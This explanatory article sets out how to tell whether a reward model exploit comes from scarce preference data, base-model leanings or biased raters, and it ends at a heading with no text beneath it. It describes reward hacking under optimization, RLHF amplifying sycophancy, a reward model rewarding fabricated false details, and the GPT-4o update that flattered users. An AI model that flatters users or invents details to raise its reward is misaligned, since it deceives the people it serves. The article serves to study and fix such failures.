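# How to tell whether a reward model exploit comes from too little preference data or from biased raters

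## What a reward model exploit is and where its error can come from

Developers of chat assistants have no formula for a good answer, so they rely on human judgments. They show people, called raters, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They collect many thousands of these comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. The developers then tune the language model to raise that number. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

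A reward model exploit is a feature of responses that the reward model scores highly even though it does not make them better by the intended standard. That standard is the quality developers want to reward, as a well-informed and careful judge would assess it. Familiar exploits include padding and agreeing with whatever the user already believes. Someone who finds an exploit will usually suspect either that there were too few comparisons or that the raters erred in a consistent direction, and these two causes need different fixes. The error may instead come from the pretrained language model that the reward model was built from, since some of its tendencies can survive training.

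### How comparisons become a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and converts the results of paired contests into strengths. If the reward model gives two responses the scores $r(y_1)$ and $r(y_2)$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

If the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. If raters choose one response with probability $p$, inverting the formula gives the matching score difference, which is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

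In reward modeling, each response typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. One comparison is too little to estimate a response's quality, so the reward model has to rely on features that many responses share. This lets it score responses no rater has seen, but it also makes exploits possible, because the model can reward a feature that is common in winning responses whether or not it was the reason they won.

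In Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley-Terry formula, each rater judges a response by its true value plus a personal error and picks the response with the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between the two errors has a logistic distribution centered on zero, the same for every pair. It therefore assumes that rater errors don't favor either response on average. If raters on average overrate flattering responses by 0.4, the difference centers on 0.4 when a flattering response is compared with one that isn't. Nothing in the comparisons distinguishes that 0.4 from real quality, so training adds it to the flattering response's score.

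### How optimization finds the errors

Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from the language model and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they change the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The KL divergence measures this movement. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For best-of-N, it is at most about $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or roughly 6 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. With this penalty, the reinforcement learning objective is the expected reward minus the KL divergence divided by $\beta$, where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimization. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$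 is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Both methods pick out responses with high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the consequence in an experiment that replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels, optimized against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing.

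Part of this follows from simple statistics. Suppose the small model's score is the true score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. Then only the fraction $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of any gain in score is real, which is half if the two variances are equal. With this kind of noise, the gold score should keep rising, but more slowly. Since it fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks those assumptions or there is some other kind of error.

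The gold model was both the rater and the standard, and it always marked the response it scored higher as the better one. The experiment therefore had no rater bias, so bias can't explain why the small models went wrong under optimization.

### Three gaps between the score and the standard

Take one prompt and two responses that differ only in the suspected feature. Write $\hat\Delta$ for the score difference that the trained reward model assigns in favor of the response with the feature. Let $\Delta_\infty$ be the difference the same model would assign, from the same base and with the same training recipe, after unlimited labels of the same kind. Let $\Delta_H$ be the log-odds of the raters' actual choices, and $\Delta^*$ the difference by the intended standard. Then

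$$\hat\Delta-\Delta^*=(\hat\Delta-\Delta_\infty)+(\Delta_\infty-\Delta_H)+(\Delta_H-\Delta^*)$$

The three parts add up to the total error whatever the numbers are. In an invented example, the feature is worth 0 by the intended standard, the raters favor it by 0.41, a model trained on unlimited labels would give it 0.55, and the actual trained model gives it 0.90. Of the total error of 0.90, 0.35 comes from having too few labels (0.90 − 0.55), 0.14 from the model or its base (0.55 − 0.41), and 0.41 from the raters (0.41 − 0). The parts can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a small total does not show that each part is small.

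The part $\hat\Delta-\Delta_\infty$ is estimation error, which is what "data scarcity" precisely means. Sun and colleagues prove, under smoothness assumptions, that the error in a reward model's predicted probabilities shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, though their bound shrinks slowly when the model represents responses by many features. Their result is about the average error over comparisons like those in training. Optimization can move a language model towards responses that are rare in those comparisons, where the estimation error may still be large.

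The part $\Delta_\infty-\Delta_H$ is what unlimited labels would not remove. One source is limited capacity. For example, no single score can reproduce raters' choices if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The other source is inherited bias, a leaning that the reward model keeps from its pretrained base rather than learning from the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence for inherited bias. It describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

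The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The difference between Llama and Gemma was largest at the start of training, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce it. With a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, the difference remained after 100,000. In another group's Llama and Gemma reward models, a large difference remained after more than 630,000. That group used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

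These results make it harder to separate the first two parts of the equation. When there are few labels, the base model's leanings fill in what the labels don't determine. More labels remove some of this influence, and the part they remove behaves like estimation error. Only the part that would remain with unlimited labels belongs to $\Delta_\infty-\Delta_H$. Since nobody can collect unlimited labels, any estimate of where the two parts divide is an extrapolation.

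The part $\Delta_H-\Delta^*$ is rater bias, meaning that the raters' judgments consistently depart from the intended standard. Scarcity and bias are only the first and last of the three parts. A developer who has ruled out scarcity therefore can't yet conclude that the raters are biased, because the error could come from the middle part.

### Why noise averages out and bias does not

Raters make both random and systematic errors, and only the random ones average out with more labels. Suppose two types of response are equally good, so that careful judges would choose each half the time. Tired raters who sometimes pick at random will still choose each type half the time. A small sample may split 55 to 45 by chance, but as labels accumulate the split approaches even, and the difference in reward that the model learns between the two types goes to zero.

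Suppose the raters choose the flawed type 60% of the time where 50% would be right. The score difference that fits their choices perfectly is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The estimate would be 0.41 from either 100 or 10,000 comparisons, but the standard error would fall from 0.20 to 0.02. The extra labels make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the correct value, which is 0.

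(Random noise does leave one trace. If careful judges would choose the better response 80% of the time and raters reverse one judgment in ten at random, the observed rate is 74%, and the learned difference falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Noise of this sort shrinks differences, but as long as raters are right more often than wrong it does not turn them around.)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general version for sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's mistaken belief. They assume unlimited data and model capacity, so the learned reward depends only on the raters' preferences. If those preferences fit the Bradley-Terry form, the reward favors agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement over correction across such pairs are positive. Raters can lean towards agreement in most pairs without meeting this condition,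 because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for agreement. For example, if raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth pair, the average log-odds and the average reward gap are both slightly negative.

Optimization then amplifies differences in reward, and can turn a mild preference among raters into nearly uniform behavior. If the two types of response are equally common at first and differ only by the earlier 0.41 in reward, the odds of the flawed type under the $e^{\beta r}$ rule become $1.5^\beta$. The language model then produces the flawed type 60% of the time at $\beta=1$, about 88% at $\beta=5$, and about 98% at $\beta=10$.

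Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models. For each of many questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling made the language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. They take their analysis to suggest that sycophancy reflects the raters' preferences more than a failure of reward modeling. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it measured $\hat\Delta$ in finished reward models, where a tilt toward agreement could come from any of the three parts.

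Rater bias can have different sources. Sycophancy has received the most attention, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines shifts in the raters' own state. Like work on sycophancy, it assumes that the reward model absorbs the bias and optimization amplifies it.

### What depends on the diagnosis

More labels from the same raters can reduce estimation error. Correcting rater bias requires different labels, from people with more expertise, better instructions or more time to check. If the reward model inherited a leaning from its base model, the fix may be a different base model or comparisons that target that leaning.

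Misdiagnosing the cause costs money and can hide the problem. If the raters are biased, more of their labels move the reward model towards 0.41 with increasing precision. Its accuracy on further labels from those raters also improves, which looks like success. A new base model trained on the old labels learns the same 0.41. If the old raters were already right and the reward model had seen too few of their judgments, switching to better raters may change little. Averaging several reward models is not a safe default either, because averaging doesn't remove errors they share.

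### Turning a suspicion into a measurement

A complaint such as "it likes waffle" is too vague to test until it is restated as a feature that someone could add to a response or remove from it. Even then, comparing average scores for responses with and without the feature can be badly misleading. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of negative responses that happen to contain more typos. The comparison would then show a large effect of sentiment even if the reward model penalized only typos.

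A counterfactual pair is two responses to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, only in the suspected feature. The exploit rate is the share of these pairs in which a judge, human or model, prefers the response with the feature. A reward model prefers the response it scores higher. The rate doesn't reflect how large the score difference is, so it helps to report the average difference as well.

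Researchers usually ask a language model to write the pairs, and it tends to change more than they asked for. For example, it may fix the spelling of a review when told only to make it negative. Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting twice. They turn a positive review negative, turn the result positive again, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have had their spelling corrected, so the effect of the correction on the score cancels. It cancels exactly only if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the feature. Rewrites that change a feature such as "more detailed" could easily fail the first condition.

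*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this double rewriting for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Across reward models and language models acting as judges, the exploit rate (called "skew rate" in the paper) exceeded 60% overall. The paper also examined 2,500 of the comparisons behind the reward models. When only one of two responses had list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model could have learned to favor lists from these choices. But converting the 65.5% into a learned difference of 0.64 and attributing it to rater bias would not be justified, because these were ordinary responses that differed in many other ways, and a list is sometimes the better format.

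All this assumes that someone already suspects a feature. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated the search for such features. They wrote 20 topics, generated user prompts for each, sampled responses from six language models and scored them with the reward model. A language model then read the scored responses and proposed features that seemed to go with high scores. For each proposed feature, they built counterfactual pairs and measured the average change in the reward model's score and how often a separate judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the response with the feature. They kept the features that raised the score most and that the judge preferred least often, had a language model write variations on them, and repeated the cycle. They validated the remaining features with three different rewriting models, so that the result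 would not depend on the quirks of one.

Their subject was Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they wrote. The search left 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on fresh prompts. The oddest find was redundant spacing. In prompts about political events and figures, the search began from a feature about spelling mistakes, which the reward model penalized, moved through repeated words, and arrived at triple spaces between words. Triple spacing raised the score by 0.41 on average, while the judge's exploit rate was 0.03. (Those figures come from a small batch used during the search. On other topics the effect often appeared, though not always.)

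Invented content had a much larger effect. For prompts about plausible but fictitious events, the search turned up fake quotations from officials. The researchers then tested a broader feature they had worded themselves, which was adding specific and subtly false details about the event. This raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the result in only 15.6% of pairs.

This reward model does not seem short of data overall. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a mixture of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated, with labels from humans and from language models under human guidance. But estimation error for a particular feature depends on how many comparisons bear on that feature, and Wang and colleagues found triple spacing in 0.0% of the responses they sampled for that topic. If the training pairs were similar, all 40 million could contain almost no evidence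 about spacing. The same rarity limits the practical danger, because optimization can't amplify triple spacing if the language model never produces it. Wang and colleagues also caution that a tuned model may never learn some of the biases they found.

The 0.41 for triple spacing is also the difference that a perfect fit would learn from raters who chose the flawed response 60% of the time, but the number alone doesn't show whether the raters did so. Claude's verdict doesn't show this either, because Claude stood in for the intended standard, not for the people or models that labeled the training data. A high score from the reward model and a low exploit rate from a good judge show that there is an exploit and roughly how large it is, $\hat\Delta-\Delta^*$. Dividing that total among its sources requires finding out what the original raters would have chosen.

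## Asking held-out raters about the exploited outputs

The most direct way to learn what the original raters would have chosen is to ask similar people. Held-out raters come from the same pool and follow the same instructions, but the reward model was not trained on their labels. Their choices on counterfactual pairs give an estimate of $\Delta_H$. The raters did not cause any gap between this estimate and the reward model's $\hat\Delta$.

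### Running the test

The pairs should come from the optimized language model, because an exploit may be rare in its earlier outputs. The developer samples responses to the same prompts from before and after optimization and looks for features that have become more common. For each suspected feature, another language model turns the optimized responses into counterfactual pairs. It rewrites each response twice so that the incidental changes from rewriting cancel. The developer then scores both versions with the reward model. If the reward model doesn't favor the version with the feature, something else raised the score, and asking raters about this feature won't explain the exploit.

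Raters choose between the two versions, shown in random order, with the same instructions, interface and time limits as the original raters. Raters with more time or knowledge would be estimating $\Delta^*$ instead. Mixing these pairs with ordinary ones also helps, since someone who sees ten pairs in a row that differ only in flattery will probably notice. Even in a single pair, an isolated feature is conspicuous, so raters may penalize it more than they would if the responses also differed in other ways. As a rough check on this, raters can compare unedited responses from before and after optimization in a second batch.

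Suppose the reward model adds 0.90 for the feature, as in the earlier invented example. If held-out raters choose the version with the feature 30% of the time, $\Delta_H$ is $\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or −0.85. The reward model has learned their preference incorrectly, whether because of too few comparisons, its base model, or limited capacity. If they choose it 70% of the time, $\Delta_H$ is 0.85 and the reward model has learned their preference almost exactly. Then either the raters are biased or the feature is a real improvement, and the votes can't distinguish between the two. If they choose it 60% of the time, $\Delta_H$ is 0.41, so the raters' preference accounts for 0.41 of the 0.90 and the reward model added the other 0.49.

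Comparing exploit rates instead of score differences can raise a false alarm. Suppose raters have a 60% chance of choosing the feature in every pair. A reward model that learned this perfectly would score the feature 0.41 higher every time, so its exploit rate would be 100%. The gap between 100% and 60% looks like a misreading, but there isn't one. The fair comparison is between the raters' 60% and the average probability that the reward model predicts, which the Bradley-Terry formula gives from the score differences. (This works only if those probabilities match raters' choices on ordinary pairs, which the developer should check first.)

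### How many judgments it takes

If $n$ independent judgments give a share $p$, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When raters split about evenly, 100 independent pairs with one judgment each estimate the preference rate to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 pairs to within about 5. In score differences, these intervals run from −0.41 to 0.41 and from −0.20 to 0.20. An even split on 100 pairs is therefore compatible with a rater bias as large as the one in the example. Even 400 pairs can miss a bias that matters, because under the $e^{\beta r}$ rule, a score difference of 0.20 at $\beta=10$ moves a language model from producing the flawed type half the time to about 88% of the time.

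These figures assume that the judgments are independent. But judgments from the same rater tend to go the same way, and so do judgments about the same prompt. A standard correction divides the number of judgments by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of judgments in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgments in the same cluster. Suppose 20 raters judge 20 pairs each and $\rho$ is 0.1. The 400 judgments are then worth about 138 independent ones, and the interval widens from 5 points to 8. Adding raters and prompts helps more than collecting extra votes on the same pairs.

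A cluster bootstrap avoids the need to guess $\rho$. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, drew prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's responses together, and recalculated the results 1,000 times. The spread of those results gives the interval. A developer running the held-out test would have to resample raters in the same way.

### Five features, one test

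Bharadwaj and colleagues ran something close to this test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, using the five features and double rewriting described earlier. They tested four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama and trained on the same preference data, and three commercial language models acting as judges. Each feature had 100 prompts. The prompts for length, lists and jargon were real questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that state an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical art. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research.

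Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Workers from the online platform Prolific judged the pairs for four features, each making at most three judgments per feature, which keeps clustering by rater small. The vagueness questions required expertise, so three of the researchers judged those pairs.

Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but the results varied by feature. The models preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority did so in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Sampling error in 100 pairs can't explain gaps that large. The models also chose the vague response much more often than the researchers did. They preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, and models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. This agreement means either that lists suited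 these questions or that the raters overrate them.

The 39.4% overstates the reward models' error, because even a perfect reward model would sometimes conflict with the majority of raters. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the response with the feature in every pair, a perfect reward model always prefers that response, but a majority of three raters will reject it in 35% of pairs. Majority votes also exaggerate raters' leanings. Raters who each reject the longer response about 61% of the time could produce majorities against it in two-thirds of pairs, so individual votes are the better basis for estimating $\Delta_H$.

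On sycophancy, people preferred the sycophantic response about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, yet the reward models conflicted with the majority of raters in 40.6% of cases. The researchers scored agreement among raters as 1 when all three agreed and 2/3 when they split two to one. Three raters choosing at random would average 75% on that scale, and the sycophancy raters averaged 74.1%. When raters agree so little, any reward model will often conflict with the majority, so the 40.6% is poor evidence that the reward models misread people's preferences. The language models acting as judges clearly differed from people, choosing the sycophantic response roughly 75 to 85% of the time.

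The people in this experiment weren't strictly held-out raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes the training collection as a mixture of datasets, and *Skywork-Reward* (2024) confirms that it used only public ones, so the Prolific workers came from a different pool than the original raters. The jargon result therefore has two possible explanations. In the sample of training comparisons described earlier, when only one response contained jargon, the recorded choice favored it 54.4% of the time. The original raters may have liked jargon more than the Prolific workers did, or they may have liked the expertise that often comes with jargon, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues favor an explanation of the second sort, in which reward models magnify small imbalances in the training labels. On the counterfactual pairs, the amount of a feature had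 an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Connecting this difference to particular labels would take influence methods, which estimate how much individual training examples affect a score.

They also tried to repair the models with further training. They took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing response, and kept that response as the loser. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary comparisons mixed in for lists and jargon, cut the average conflict from 39.4% to 32.5% and the average gap between the models' and people's preference rates from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

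| Feature | Agreement among raters | Change in conflict after retraining, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 85.7% | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 77.3% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 71.9% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | 74.1% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | 80.7% | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute the slight worsening for lists and sycophancy to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favored those features more than people did.

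If a thousand extra pairs fix an exploit, that doesn't show that a shortage of data caused it. The labels on these pairs came from a rule under which the feature always lost, so the same training would also suppress a preference that the reward model had learned from raters.

### Why ordinary test accuracy is not enough

Developers already measure how often the reward model agrees with raters on comparisons set aside from the training data. This check is cheaper, but a reward model can do well on it and still have a serious exploit. If the exploited feature differs between the two responses in only 1% of the test pairs, getting all of those pairs wrong lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. Optimization then steers the language model towards responses like the ones the reward model wrongly preferred.

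Even before any optimization, good overall agreement with raters can hide a scorer's weakness at picking the best response. In the main experiment of Landesberg's audit, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference ratings, which many teams would accept. Yet best-of-4 selection using GPT-5's scores captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. GPT-5 found the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

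Most of the agreement between GPT-5 and the reference ratings came from differences between prompts. Some prompts drew weak responses from every model, and all of those responses scored low both with GPT-5 and in the reference ratings. That raises the overall correlation but doesn't help anyone choose among four answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the response pairs within a prompt were tied.

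Only some of this applies to reward models. They usually return finely graded scores, so ties are rare, and the standard accuracy test already compares responses to the same prompt. But a reward model's test accuracy can still look high because many test pairs contain one obviously worse response. In the same way, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 when Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, although GPT-5 was no better at ranking the original four responses.

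The size of the gap varies with the judge. On a smaller sample, the newer GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69.4% of the possible improvement. Landesberg didn't train a language model against any of these judges and offers the link to RLHF as an analogy. Held-out raters therefore need to see the optimized outputs.

### When the raters are divided

An even split can mean that nobody cares about the feature, or that half the raters like it and half dislike it. The Bradley-Terry model treats both as a reward difference of zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. After setting aside pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They read samples of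 the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. Verbosity was a likely cause in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement came from taste or from prompts with more than one reasonable reading.

Reward models gave about as large a score difference where raters disagreed as where they agreed, even when Zhang and colleagues trained them on every individual vote. Using the size of that difference to identify divided pairs worked slightly worse than chance. Reward models that predict the spread of opinion as well as the average did better, though far from perfectly. In the held-out test, a large score difference on an evenly divided pair therefore misrepresents the rater pool, even though half the raters would agree with the model's preference.

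*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings often form clusters or opposing camps instead of scattering around an average. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that comparisons alone can't determine both the average and the spread. It proposes two extra yes-or-no questions about each response, asking whether its quality clears a lower bar and whether it clears a higher one. Reward models trained with the answers beat the alternatives on four datasets where raters disagreed.

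Three votes per pair are too few to show whether raters are split into camps. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) notes that a two-to-one split on a hate-speech label may only mean that one person misread the post. Having each rater judge several pairs with the same feature is more informative. If each rater judges ten pairs, about 89% of indifferent raters will choose the output with the feature three to seven times. If there are two camps, many raters will choose it nearly always or almost never. This conflicts with the earlier advice to collect few judgments from each person, so a developer who suspects camps has to pay for more judgments overall.

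Some answers may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people will choose when asked, even if they had no view beforehand. Showing some raters the same pair again a few days later partially checks for this. If their answers change about half the time, the original vote shouldn't count as evidence for or against bias.

### When the raters share the bias

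A favorable result is the most dangerous one, because held-out raters can share the original raters' bias. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how this can happen. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive behavior. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

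Before the release, OpenAI A/B tested the new version with a small number of users. They seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good too, though none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

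*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a clearer warning. Employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to come back daily, but that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate people. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

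The users in the A/B test came from the same population as the users whose ratings fed the reward signal. If that population overrates flattery, the test repeats the error and appears to confirm that the reward signal is sound. An A/B test also isolates the effect of flattery less well than a set of counterfactual pairs, because users were responding to whole versions of the model and some may have liked this one for other reasons.

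This is still not a proven case of rater bias. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that several changes, including the thumbs signal, better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Both accounts involve a decision about how much users' taste for flattery should count, as well as the taste itself. Neither describes an experiment that removed one change at a time or checked whether the reward signal exaggerated what users wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the version it restored was also too sycophantic, so if the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't have been the only cause.

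Users may also have welcomed some of the warmth. When OpenAI later released a less validating model, some users complained that it was cold. Sycophancy was a fault under OpenAI's own published guidelines, so outputs could be judged against an intended standard, but that standard could not be derived from users' votes.

Experiments show the same preference more directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best,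 but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

These results seem to conflict with the even split that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. One plausible reason is that their Prolific workers were reading responses addressed to someone else, while the people choosing among three chatbots had just talked to all three. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 9% difference in rated quality appeared in hypothetical situations as well as live conversations. Still, if the training labels came from users rating their own conversations, a panel of strangers reading transcripts could miss some of the bias.

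The result also depends on which responses raters compare. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and randomly assigned 398 people across two studies to talk to one version each. The version told to put accuracy first gave correct answers 81.9% of the time when a simulated user pushed back, against 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Yet people rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any other. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the model without special instructions, which already agreed with users a good deal. A held-out test that compared the model's usual responses with more flattering ones could therefore find no preference for flattery, while one that compared them with more candid responses would find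 that people preferred the less accurate answers.

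## Relabeling with better-informed evaluators

To detect a bias that held-out raters share with the original raters, the developer needs informed evaluators, who have more expertise, time, evidence or assistance than the original raters had. The developer can use their choices to estimate $\Delta^*$, the score difference by the intended standard. If ordinary raters judge the same pairs, subtracting the informed evaluators' score difference from theirs gives an estimate of the rater bias, $\Delta_H-\Delta^*$.

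### Running the comparison

The developer gives the same pairs to a group of informed evaluators and to a group of new raters from the original pool. Neither group sees the original labels or the reward model's scores. The developer also doesn't tell them which feature is under suspicion, because evaluators who know that it is flattery, for example, will look for it.

New raters from the original pool provide a baseline, because many labels change whenever someone judges a pair again. Suppose there are 400 counterfactual pairs, each with one original label. In every pair, raters from the original pool have a 60% chance of choosing the version with the feature, while informed evaluators are indifferent and have a 50% chance. If all these choices are independent, the informed evaluators will reverse about 200 of the original labels, but new raters from the original pool would reverse about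 192, so a high number of reversals doesn't by itself show that the original raters were biased.

What differs is the direction of the changes. The informed evaluators move 120 labels away from the feature and 80 towards it, while the new raters move 96 each way. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired choices, compares the two directions. If $b$ labels move one way and $c$ the other, it computes

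$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Here $z$ is $40/\sqrt{200}$, or about 2.8, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 200. (If the same evaluators judge many pairs, the test needs the correction for clustering described earlier.)

The batch should also include ordinary pairs from the training data. If relabeling changes the labels on those pairs in no particular direction, but mostly shifts labels against the suspected feature on pairs that test it, the original raters were probably biased toward that feature. If the changes on both kinds of pairs are equally scattered, the original labels were noisy but not biased.

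Random noise can also make the label changes lean in one direction. In the earlier example of random noise, raters chose the better response 74% of the time, where careful judges would have chosen it 80% of the time. If the suspected feature makes responses worse, relabeling such pairs would shift the labels six percentage points against it, even though the raters weren't biased. Random noise doesn't reverse an overall preference, so the clearest evidence of bias is a feature that raters favor and informed evaluators don't. When both groups lean the same way, the developer has to estimate the noise, for example by showing raters some pairs twice. Raters who randomly reverse one judgment in ten will contradict themselves on about 18% of repeated pairs.

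### Retraining on the new labels

Even a clear rater bias may not have caused the exploit. To check, the developer replaces the labels on a sample of training pairs with the informed evaluators' labels, trains a new reward model on them, and measures the feature's effect on the score again. For comparison, the developer trains a second reward model on fresh labels from ordinary raters for the same pairs, using the same base model and settings. The number of pairs must stay fixed because adding pairs would also reduce estimation error. Repeating the training runs with different random seeds shows how much the result varies by chance.

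If the feature's effect falls only with the informed labels, rater bias contributed to the exploit. If it falls equally with both sets of new labels, the original labels probably favored the feature by chance. If it falls with neither set, the cause may be the base model, limited capacity, or too few comparisons relevant to the feature.

Relabeling can improve the reward model without lowering its exploit rate. In the invented example from the start, perfect labels would remove the raters' 0.41, reducing the total from 0.90 to about 0.49 if the other two parts stayed the same. The new reward model would still prefer the feature in every pair, so its exploit rate would remain at 100%.

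Informed evaluators are also likely to be more consistent, which lowers estimation error for the same number of labels. The developer could mistake that improvement for a reduction in rater bias. To check, the developer can reverse some of the informed labels at random until they are as inconsistent as the originals. If retraining on them still shrinks the effect, greater consistency doesn't explain the reduction.

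*RLTHF* (2025) shows why the relabeler must not have learned from the original raters. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels in each of two public datasets, one of assistant conversations and one of summaries. They then reversed the labels that the reward model disagreed with, 25% for the conversations and 20% for the summaries. Language models trained directly on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the same number of pairs with the original labels.

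A relabeler of this kind can correct scattered mistakes because correct labels on similar pairs outnumber them. But if the raters consistently favored flattery, the reward model would learn to favor it too and would tend to reverse the labels that had gone against it. The gain in *RLTHF* is therefore good evidence that the labels were noisy, but it doesn't rule out rater bias.

### What hurried evaluators miss

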